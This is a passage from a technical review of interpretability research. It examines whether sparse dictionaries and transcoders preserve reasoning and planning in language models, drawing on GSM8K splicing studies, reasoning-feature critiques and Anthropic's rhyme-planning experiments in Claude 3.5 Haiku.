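Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, transferred features from one prompt to another in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. One version of each prompt had three worked examples before the problem, and the other had only the problem.

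They trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 2, using only the last token of each prompt. Then they ran the plain prompt, replaced the strengths of K latents with their values from the prompt with worked examples, decoded the result and let the model continue. They measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the swap consistently raised this log probability. With the larger of two dictionary sizes, swapping just two latents raised it by more than 3.2. If these are natural logarithms, the answer became about 25 times as likely, though an answer that started at one in 10,000 would still be very unlikely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the swap did not reliably raise the log probability and often lowered it.

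The result is hard to interpret because, in a control experiment on the larger model, randomly chosen latents often raised the log probability more than the latents that differed most between the prompts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein concluded that the useful information is spread over many moderately active latents.

Other explanations are possible. The random latents were reportedly drawn from the whole dictionary, which had at least 10,000 entries. If the dictionary was sparse, most of them would have been inactive on both prompts, and swapping them would have changed nothing. Part of the gain could then come simply from passing the activation through the dictionary. A run with no latents swapped would test this.

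Each type of prompt also had its own separately trained dictionary. Latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 500 in the other, so if the swapped strengths came from different dictionaries, the swap would have been close to arbitrary.

Even if we accept its results, the experiment provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning. The model did not write a solution, and the researchers did not measure how often it gave the right answer. Layer 2 is also very early in a model with 32 layers. Features there may indicate that the prompt contains worked examples, or what format the answer should take, without contributing to the arithmetic.

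### Edits that keep the reconstruction error

Galichin and colleagues' edits, like other steering, left the reconstruction error in place, so they cannot show what splicing would remove.

Other reasoning studies deliberately preserve the reconstruction error. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on reasoning traces for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find which features help the model reach a correct final answer, they assigned credit to each feature by working backwards from the outcome of whole solutions.

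Amplifying the identified features raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.8% on GSM8K and from 63.0% to 66.0% on MATH-500. The method adds the error term back after each edit to avoid degrading performance, so these scores do not measure the damage from replacing activations with sparse reconstructions.

Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked features. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% after removing random features. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than random removal caused.

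This is good evidence that damage to a small part of an activation can harm mathematics much more than other abilities. A dictionary that failed to reconstruct that part could produce the same pattern when spliced in. But Li and colleagues removed features they had found, while splicing removes whatever the dictionary lacks. Their experiment gives no evidence that the missing part is especially important for mathematics.

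### Features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

A feature that is active during reasoning may detect only the words that tend to accompany reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argued that sparsity makes this likely and tested whether it happens.

Their argument uses a toy model in which an activation from a reasoning trace has two parts:

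h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that appears in many traces, such as the word "wait". The vector g differs from trace to trace and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The average squared length of g is 1 for any k.

Ma and colleagues gave the toy model a perfect dictionary W, with exactly one latent for the cue and one for each of the other directions, all at right angles. The only source of error is the sparsity penalty. The latent strengths z minimise

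‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The directions are at right angles, so each latent can be worked out separately. The best choice shrinks each component of h by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so each component shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and is still easy to detect. If g is spread over four directions, a typical component has a size of about 0.5 and also stays nonzero. If g is spread over 100 directions, a typical component is only 0.1, and about 95 of the 100 become zero. The reconstruction misses about 92% of the squared length of g with 100 directions, compared with 13% with four, even though the total amount of varying information is the same.

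Ma and colleagues proved that the recovered part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they proved a similar result for TopK dictionaries. The toy model shows how a dictionary could lose information even if it had a direction for everything and its encoder did exactly what its objective rewards. This is a third possible cause of lost information, alongside missing directions and a badly trained encoder.

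Whether the loss would hurt reasoning depends on what the varying part contains. Ma and colleagues describe it as the differences between equivalent versions of a trace, such as phrasing and how the solution divides into steps. A model could lose much of that and still reach the right answer. The loss would matter more if intermediate results, such as the value of x found three lines earlier, were also spread over many weak directions. The mechanism is not specific to reasoning, because it would affect any information spread thinly enough. Ma and colleagues present the toy model only as motivation for their experiments.

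Those experiments compared latent activity on reasoning traces with activity on ordinary text from the Pile. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most. When a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activated each latent were inserted into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the latents became measurably more active.

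The range depends on a lenient threshold, since it counts latents whose activity rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. It also uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The configuration with the lowest total was Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, where 23 of the 100 latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). On the same dataset, 66 latents in Gemma-3-4B at layer 27 did.

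Ma and colleagues also tested Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. On mathematics traces, 77 of the top 100 latents responded to inserted words, and on traces about general questions, 59 did. Ma and colleagues chose these latents with their own method, so the latents are not necessarily the 46 that Galichin and colleagues identified. But those 46 were found using particular words, so they probably have the same problem.

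For latents that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate each latent, and it paraphrased reasoning traces in a way meant to make the latent inactive. It found counterexamples for all 248 latents tested, and none of the latents met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

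Under this strict definition, a latent fails if it responds to some text that contains no reasoning or stops responding when a trace is reworded, so one that partly tracks reasoning and partly tracks style would fail. The researchers also cut every text in the main comparison into 64-token pieces, which are too short for most multi-step arguments, so a latent that responds to the structure of a long solution would have been hard to find.

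The study is strong evidence against calling such latents "reasoning features", but it is less relevant to splicing. A reconstruction uses all the active latents, and dozens of them could jointly preserve an intermediate result even if none represented reasoning by itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning information may be distributed this way.

Their small steering experiment contrasts with Galichin and colleagues' gains. In Gemma-3-12B, amplifying one of the top three latents left AIME accuracy unchanged, and amplifying either of the other two lowered it, in one case from 26.7% to 10.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the lowest result suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering can disrupt a model's output in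 ways that have little to do with reasoning.

### Dictionaries trained on reasoning traces

Distribution shift could also explain a loss of reasoning under splicing. Galichin and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they ran it to find out whether reasoning training creates new features.

They first trained an SAE on a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using web text. Then they continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning traces, or on both. At each stage, they checked how many of their 46 features had a close match in the dictionary, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

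| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 0% |
| Reasoning | Web text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The second row matters most for splicing. The dictionary came from the right model but was trained on web text, and it had none of the 46 features. Anyone who spliced such a dictionary into a reasoning model to test it on mathematics would be using a dictionary that lacks these features.

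That does not prove accuracy would fall. The web-text dictionary might represent the same information with a combination of other directions, which the matching test would miss. The features may also affect when the model hesitates more than whether its algebra is correct. Still, a fair test of reasoning needs a dictionary trained on the same kind of text as the solutions.

Some dictionaries have now been trained on reasoning traces. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes one trained on a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Li and colleagues trained theirs entirely on traces, in contexts of 2,048 tokens. The average MATH-500 solution from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model is about twice that long, so training on traces does not fully remove the problem of unfamiliar lengths.

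Some dictionaries trained on reasoning traces are unsuitable for splicing into a model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains one on activations averaged over each of 430,122 sentences, allowing three active latents per sentence. Like dictionaries trained on turn averages, it can capture broad types of content but cannot replace each token's activation.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also works with larger units. Its dictionary compresses each step of a solution into a few active features, and a small language model then rewrites the step from those features and the preceding text. The method reconstructs text, so it produces no activation to put back into the original model.

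Their comparison with ordinary token-level SAEs is more relevant. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the latents whether a step was correct. Always guessing the more common label was about 70.5% accurate on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Classifiers using token-level latents were 74.4% accurate on GSM8K and 86.9% on MATH-500. The step-level dictionaries did better on GSM8K, with 80.6% at best, but slightly worse on MATH-500, with 86.2%.

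Ordinary latents therefore contain some information about whether a step is correct, at least on MATH-500. Unlike steering, this test uses the latents without the reconstruction error. But the comparison does not include a classifier trained on the original activations, so we can't tell how much information the dictionary lost. Predicting that a step is wrong is also much easier than writing the right one.

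### Accuracy with sparse features in place

The obvious experiment is to splice in a dictionary, let the model write complete solutions and count the correct answers. A brief search found no published study that reports accuracy on GSM8K, MATH or coding problems under ordinary splicing, with dictionaries trained on either web pages or reasoning traces. *Resa* (2025) describes keeping a frozen dictionary inside a model while fine-tuning it for reasoning. Fine-tuning lets the model adapt to the dictionary, so even a good score would not show how much an unadapted model loses.

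Splicing studies still tend to measure next-token loss. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses splicing experiments on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's average loss. The limit depends on the spliced model's loss, the change caused by reconstruction and how often new text needs latents absent from an earlier sample. The paper counts the limit as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. A model can meet that standard and still be unable to solve a two-step problem. Neither the limit nor the low delta loss that Lieberum and colleagues found on mathematics text shows whether a model's answers are right.

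Their layer comparison is more useful for planning a test of reasoning. In Llama-3-8B, dictionaries at later layers reconstructed activations better, and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. A test that used only a late layer could therefore make reasoning look more robust than it is. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small.

Hu and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They wanted to understand what reasoning training changes in a model, so they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made from it. In every layer of the reasoning model, they replaced the MLP with the base model's MLP plus a small transcoder:

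new MLP output = base MLP output + sparse correction

The correction, which the researchers call a transcoder adapter, is a sum of a few features chosen from 8,192 per layer. They trained five versions, with average L0 values from 0.1 to 10, on about 380 million tokens of reasoning traces. They trained each version to match both the reasoning model's predictions and its internal activations.

This is a much easier task than splicing. The base model's MLPs still run in full and the attention layers come from the reasoning model, so only the changes to the MLPs have to pass through sparse features. Any arithmetic the base model could already do in its MLPs needs no reconstruction. This is probably why an L0 of 10 or less was enough, whereas full reconstruction typically needs an L0 of 20 to 200.

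The modified models wrote coherent solutions thousands of tokens long. In a second pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, the modified model was nearly as accurate as the original reasoning model, but a gap remained in the 7-billion-parameter pair. Hu and colleagues attributed the gap to the training text, which came from a different reasoning model, because ordinary fine-tuning of the MLPs on the same text left a similar gap.

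The 7-billion-parameter hybrid averaged 29.4% on four benchmarks (AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond) without any correction, and 55.2% with the adapter at an L0 of 1.4. At least some of what reasoning training adds can therefore be represented very sparsely, which is evidence that sparse features can support long solutions.

A large part of that gain may have little to do with reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues identified 811 features, out of about 229,000, that were active almost only on formatting tokens in the prompt. Adding only these features raised the hybrid's average accuracy to 46.5%, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. The hybrid had often produced repetitive text, so these features may mainly have restored coherent output. Similarly, splicing could make a model look as if it had lost the ability to reason by damaging a few formatting features.

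The researchers also removed the formatting features and others that promote words such as "wait", about 5,600 features in total. Responses became less than half as long, but accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks, AIME 2025, where it dropped from 26% to 20%. As in Galichin and colleagues' experiment, trace length was a poor guide to reasoning quality.

Hu and colleagues' figures on repetitive text allow a rough test of compounding. They stopped a response when one repeated pattern filled more than a quarter of any 200-token stretch. If the risk of this per token were the same on both tests, the rate on AIME 2025 should follow from the rate on MATH-500 and the lengths of the responses, about 13,000 and 4,000 tokens:

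| L0 of the adapter | Repetition on MATH-500 | Expected on AIME 2025 from length | Observed on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 2.8% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 4.3 | 2.0% | 6% | 13.0% |
| 1.4 | 2.4% | 8% | 17.7% |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 15% | 27.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 11% | 26.7% |

With the densest adapter, response length alone can account for the higher rate of repetition on AIME. Repetition with the sparser adapters was roughly twice as common as length would predict, so the risk per token seems to have been higher on the harder problems. The original reasoning model almost never repeated itself on either test. The estimate is crude because it uses average lengths and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each attempted ten times.

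The adapters differed much less in accuracy than in repetition rate. Hu and colleagues suspect that responses mostly broke down on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the extra repetition on hard problems may have lost few correct answers.

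## Planning: rhyming poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Planning rarely produces a separate answer that can be graded, so researchers have looked inside models for features that represent a word well before the model writes it. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic reported finding such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, and changing whole lines of verse by editing those features. This should have been very difficult if sparse dictionaries lost most of what a model uses for planning, so the result is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim.

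*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Haiku.

### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer l, with residual stream x(l), the feature strengths a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

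a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

E(l) is the encoder at layer l, and D(k→l) is the decoder from features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. Models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer represent this as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at layer 1.

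Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest for each had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

### Running on the transcoder alone

To run a model on its transcoder, the experimenter replaces every MLP output with the prediction ŷ and computes attention as usual. Later features then receive activations altered by earlier replacements, as they do when dictionaries are spliced in sequence.

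With the largest transcoder in place, the 18-layer model's top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial tokens, the researchers used only short passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Since the original model was right on every prompt, retained capability R on this sample is about 0.5.

The filter probably makes the damage look worse than it would on ordinary text, because it selects cases where the top tokens have similar probabilities. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 35% and the next most likely token 33%, a tiny error can reverse their order. But the test also avoids some damage, because the attention outputs never pass through the transcoder. The figure applies only to the 18-layer model, and Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

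Repeating the same measurement for different kinds of prompt would give direct evidence on whether the damage is uneven. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on suitable prompts, which tested factual recall, arithmetic and in-context learning, among other things, but they report only the overall match.

### Building an attribution graph

A model that loses half of these predictions is a poor guide to how the original works. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build what they call a local replacement model, which takes three things from the original model's run on that prompt:

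- **Error terms.** At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
- **Attention patterns.** They fix how much each token draws on each earlier token.
- **Normalisation factors.** They fix the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each component reads it.

With these aids, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however poor the transcoder.

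Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The researchers can then draw a graph in which each node is an active feature, a prompt token, an error term or a possible output. The edge from node s to node t has the value

edge = strength of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units from features for Texas, 1 from features for capital cities and 1 from an error node. The graph explains 80% of its input. The remaining 20% is unexplained because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

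A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than errors. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that the researchers can trace from the output back to the prompt's tokens. In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness on that prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

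Reconstruction errors compound along a path. If they supply 20% of the input at every step, the traceable share falls to 33% after five steps. A long computation will therefore be harder to trace than a short one, even if the transcoder reconstructs every step equally well.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that Haiku improvised, starting a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

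The attribution graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the newline token, before the second line began. At that token, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features strengthened features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

To test this account, the researchers changed features in the original model. Suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme, or injecting other features, strongly changed the probabilities of the last word. They also tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only at the newline.

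The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline activated features that precede comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the line partway through and ended it with "a powerful habit". They also had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times under each of several edits, and the line's structure changed to suit the new ending.

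For a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, that would be 35 successes out of 50, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the original second line ended in "night". The model instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after the "green" injection, and a line describing the path of "a lone white rabbit" after the "rabbit" injection. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected features overrode the rhyme. In another published example, a "rabbit" injection produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

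### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The same method revealed a two-step inference that Haiku makes without writing out the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to inject the features more strongly.

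A transcoder can predict MLP outputs accurately and still compute them differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties favored this. Another toy example, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows that ordinary transcoders can also diverge from the original mechanism.

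Some of the direct path in the Dallas graph could therefore be a product of the transcoder, while the California swap supports the two-step path. The problem would be more serious for a model running on the transcoder alone. A learned shortcut from Dallas to Austin works for Dallas but may give the wrong answer when a prompt combines places or facts in an unfamiliar way.

### What the rabbit features prove

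The poem experiment shows that dictionaries can capture some of a model's planning. Haiku's transcoder had features for the planned word at the token where they mattered, and changing those features affected the original model's output. But the experiment did not measure how much of the planning survived, so it does not test the claim that planning survives less well than other abilities.

As in the steering experiments on reasoning, the reconstruction error stayed in place. Ameisen and colleagues describe their edits as changing the MLP outputs only by the intervention itself. Suppressing "rabbit" could therefore have tipped the model towards "habit" whether the features supplied 30% or 90% of what Haiku needs to write a couplet, with the error terms supplying the rest.

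Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that in the others, the transcoder may have missed the features or Haiku may not have planned the lines. The transcoder could therefore have missed a plan in anywhere from none to about half of the poems.

An experiment without a dictionary could help distinguish undetected planning from improvisation. For a poem with no visible planning features, the researchers could replace the entire activation at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme. If the ending changed to suit the new rhyme, the activation must have contained information about the ending that the transcoder did not reveal. If the ending stayed the same, improvisation would be more likely, although the plan could be stored at another token.

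Lindsey and colleagues also chose their published case studies from the prompts on which their graphs gave satisfying insight, which they estimate were about a quarter of those they tried. This selection matters more because the failures are not random, as some types of prompt are especially difficult for the method.

Some in-context learning depends on attention. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, because the attention patterns come from the original run.

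In another case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. They attribute the error nodes to the unusual text, which makes this an example of distribution shift rather than evidence about reasoning in particular.

A defender of the poem result could reply that editing a few features redirected whole lines. If the plan were stored mainly in the error terms, which were not edited, they should have kept steering the model towards its original ending. Instead, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often building a new sentence around it. The features must therefore have considerable control over the plan, and the edits are stronger evidence of this than a feature merely being active.

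This reply is weaker because the edits often had to be so strong. To change an output, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength, though setting them to zero should have been enough to remove them. They also often injected new features at well above their usual strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their edits capture the mechanisms incompletely. Part of the original plan may have remained in the error terms, where a stronger edit could overpower it. It may also be because their edits apply only over a limited range of layers.

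Controlling which word ends a line is also different from being able to write the line. The "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many contexts, not only when the model was planning, so a dictionary can learn it from ordinary text. Writing a grammatical line about a meadow that ends with that word requires further computation over several tokens, and in these experiments the model did that computation with its attention and error terms intact.

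The poems are therefore good evidence that a dictionary can capture which word a model is planning to write, but much weaker evidence that the model could use the plan if its activations were replaced by the dictionary's reconstructions.

### Does Gemma 2 2B plan?

According to Neuronpedia, other groups have since built their own versions of the method, applied them to open models such as Gemma-2-2B, and reproduced many of the original findings. The replications do not show conclusively whether small open models plan their rhymes.

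*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that applies to any text. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions. First, the word must be among those the feature's direction makes most likely. Second, subtracting that direction at an earlier token must change the next token, change at least one token leading up to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

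The researchers gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so they concluded that the model had improvised.

They then applied the test to 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. The results indicated planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and were unclear for the rest. In one planning case, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Features promoting the later word "sort" were active before the model wrote "digits". When they suppressed these features, the model began a different program, which did not sort the digits and failed the tests.

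The base version of Gemma-2-2B, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems about 1% of the time. Planning problems may be easier to disrupt, although the difference here came from training, not from replacing activations.

At least one of the planning cases is doubtful. For a problem about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for a "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model had processed only an introduction and the words "Write a function to find", and nothing yet indicated that the problem involved tetrahedral numbers. The feature therefore cannot have been a plan for that formula, even though it passed the test, and suppressing it must have disrupted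 the answer in some other way.

A negative result is also uncertain, because the test can find only plans that the dictionary has a feature for. Jacopin (2026) reports evidence of planning in the same model, Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods applied to the residual stream failed to detect it, and only steering with a cross-layer transcoder succeeded. As in Haiku, the effect was concentrated at a single token, but that token was the last one in the prompt rather than the newline.

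If both teams are right about what they measured, the choice of tool can determine whether planning is visible. Nainani and colleagues used ordinary SAEs trained on the outputs of each MLP, and these may have lacked the features that Jacopin's transcoder contained. The different results could also come from the prompts or from what each team counted as planning.

Jacopin also found that particular attention heads carry the decision to the output. Attribution graphs leave out this step because they fix the attention patterns, so a transcoder could reconstruct the planned word perfectly and still leave the step unexplained.

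### Larger open models and short-range plans

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose the words that lead up to it. They tested for both in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a 163,840-feature transcoder for each MLP.

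Their simplest task is choosing between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" as the next word. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Always choosing "a" would be right on 77% of this dataset, so a model with no planning ability could still have fairly high overall accuracy.

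The researchers found features for the planned word and tested whether the models used them. Setting the features to zero lowered performance on the "an" examples. On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance, while multiplying random features did not. Much of the effect passed through other features that promote "a" or "an", so the effect did not come only from a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

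Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed the task even though they had some of these features. In a related task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Finding a planning feature therefore does not show that the intact model can plan reliably, let alone that it could do so with its activations replaced by a dictionary's reconstructions.

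Rhyming was harder. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under steering and from the original lines, then asked the model to finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from those lines. It succeeded about equally often with both kinds.

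The circuits suggest a simpler process. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first, retrieves the rhyme sound and uses it to choose a word. A few circuits in the largest model did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer short stories, larger models more often adapted the words before the target word to form a suitable phrase. This planning spans only a few words, whereas whole lines changed in Haiku.

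Two groups worked with whole activations instead of sparse dictionaries. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes metrics for implicit planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering. Hanna and Ameisen say it studies poetry in different models with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. A probe can use information that a sparse dictionary would miss.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found little planning at the line break. In Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation there, more accurately in larger models. They then replaced activations to see which ones affected the rhyme, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the one at the line break. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, made little use of the rhyme information there.

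This fits the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3, which retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line only when the model needs it. Rhyme information at a token is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there.

None of these studies shows a model planning without the reconstruction error. Hanna and Ameisen include error terms in their graphs and add each edit to the original MLP output. Nainani and colleagues steer the original model. They remove most latents when searching for a circuit but do not explain what happens to the errors. *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui do not need a dictionary for their tests, so there is no reconstruction error to remove. It is unknown whether Haiku could still write its line about the rabbit, or Qwen3 still choose "an" before "accountant", if the error terms were deleted.

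## Four explanations of uneven damage

Splicing has hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. Dictionaries that barely affected GPT-2 small on short passages removed almost all its accuracy on long stories, and Gemma Scope's dictionaries did more harm on parliamentary speeches than on mathematics problems. At least four explanations are possible, and each suggests a different repair.

The explanation closest to the original claim is that sparse features capture abstract computation poorly. A word or topic may have its own direction, while a rule inferred from examples may be spread thinly over many directions, or may not be a sum of directions at all. If so, reasoning would suffer even with a dictionary trained on the right text, and researchers would need a different kind.

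Distribution shift is a more ordinary possibility. A dictionary trained on short English web pages may fail on long documents, other languages or worked solutions simply because it wasn't trained on such text, regardless of the abilities the text requires. If so, training the dictionary on similar text should remove most of the damage.

Small errors may also compound. A long task has more steps at which an error can ruin the answer, so reasoning can look fragile even if splicing does equal harm at every step, and in that case only a lower error rate would help.

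Finally, the errors may fall in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. Squared error measures only an error's length, but errors of the same length may have little effect on later layers in one direction and a large effect in another. A task that depends on a sensitive direction could fail even when the overall error is small. Training dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations might fix this.

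### How the cases fit

| Case | Explanations that fit | Explanation that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small fails on long stories | Distribution shift | Compounding over written tokens, because the answer is one word |
| Gemma Scope does the most harm on Europarl | Distribution shift | Abstract computation, because speeches need no special reasoning |
| Gemma 2 loses accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag | Sensitive directions | Abstract computation, because the order of the two tests reverses in the largest model |
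| LLaVA-Next gives incoherent answers | Distribution shift | Abstract computation, because even basic fluency fails |
| Gemma-4-E2B fails with a dictionary at layer 12 | Abstract computation, sensitive directions | Distribution shift, because the dictionary's training data came from the task |
| Reconstructed task vectors lose much of their effect | Distribution shift, sensitive directions | Abstract computation, because cleaned vectors work |
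| Latents scatter the layout of a graph learned in context | Abstract computation, distribution shift | Compounding, because the researchers examined the latents directly |
| Reasoning hybrids repeat themselves on long solutions | Compounding | Distribution shift, because the adapters learned from reasoning traces |
| Haiku's transcoder shows no plan in about half the poems | Abstract computation, if Haiku did plan those lines | Compounding, because the researchers looked for the plan before the line began |

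Distribution shift explains the most cases. One of them is the failure of GPT-2's layer 0 dictionary past position 128, the only case with a nearly certain cause.

However, unfamiliar text does not always cause damage, as the results for the base Gemma 2 9B dictionaries on chat replies showed. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) similarly reports that dictionaries trained mainly on chats and the Pile had high loss-recovered scores on Wikipedia articles in both models tested. But the Pile includes Wikipedia, so the shift was slight, and loss recovered is a lenient measure.

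Errors that compound as a model writes tokens cannot explain losses on tests where it writes nothing. MMLU and HellaSwag have fixed answer options, so a wrong token never becomes part of the input. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned vectors, draws the same distinction. Imperfect reconstruction of the compressed passages barely changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions.

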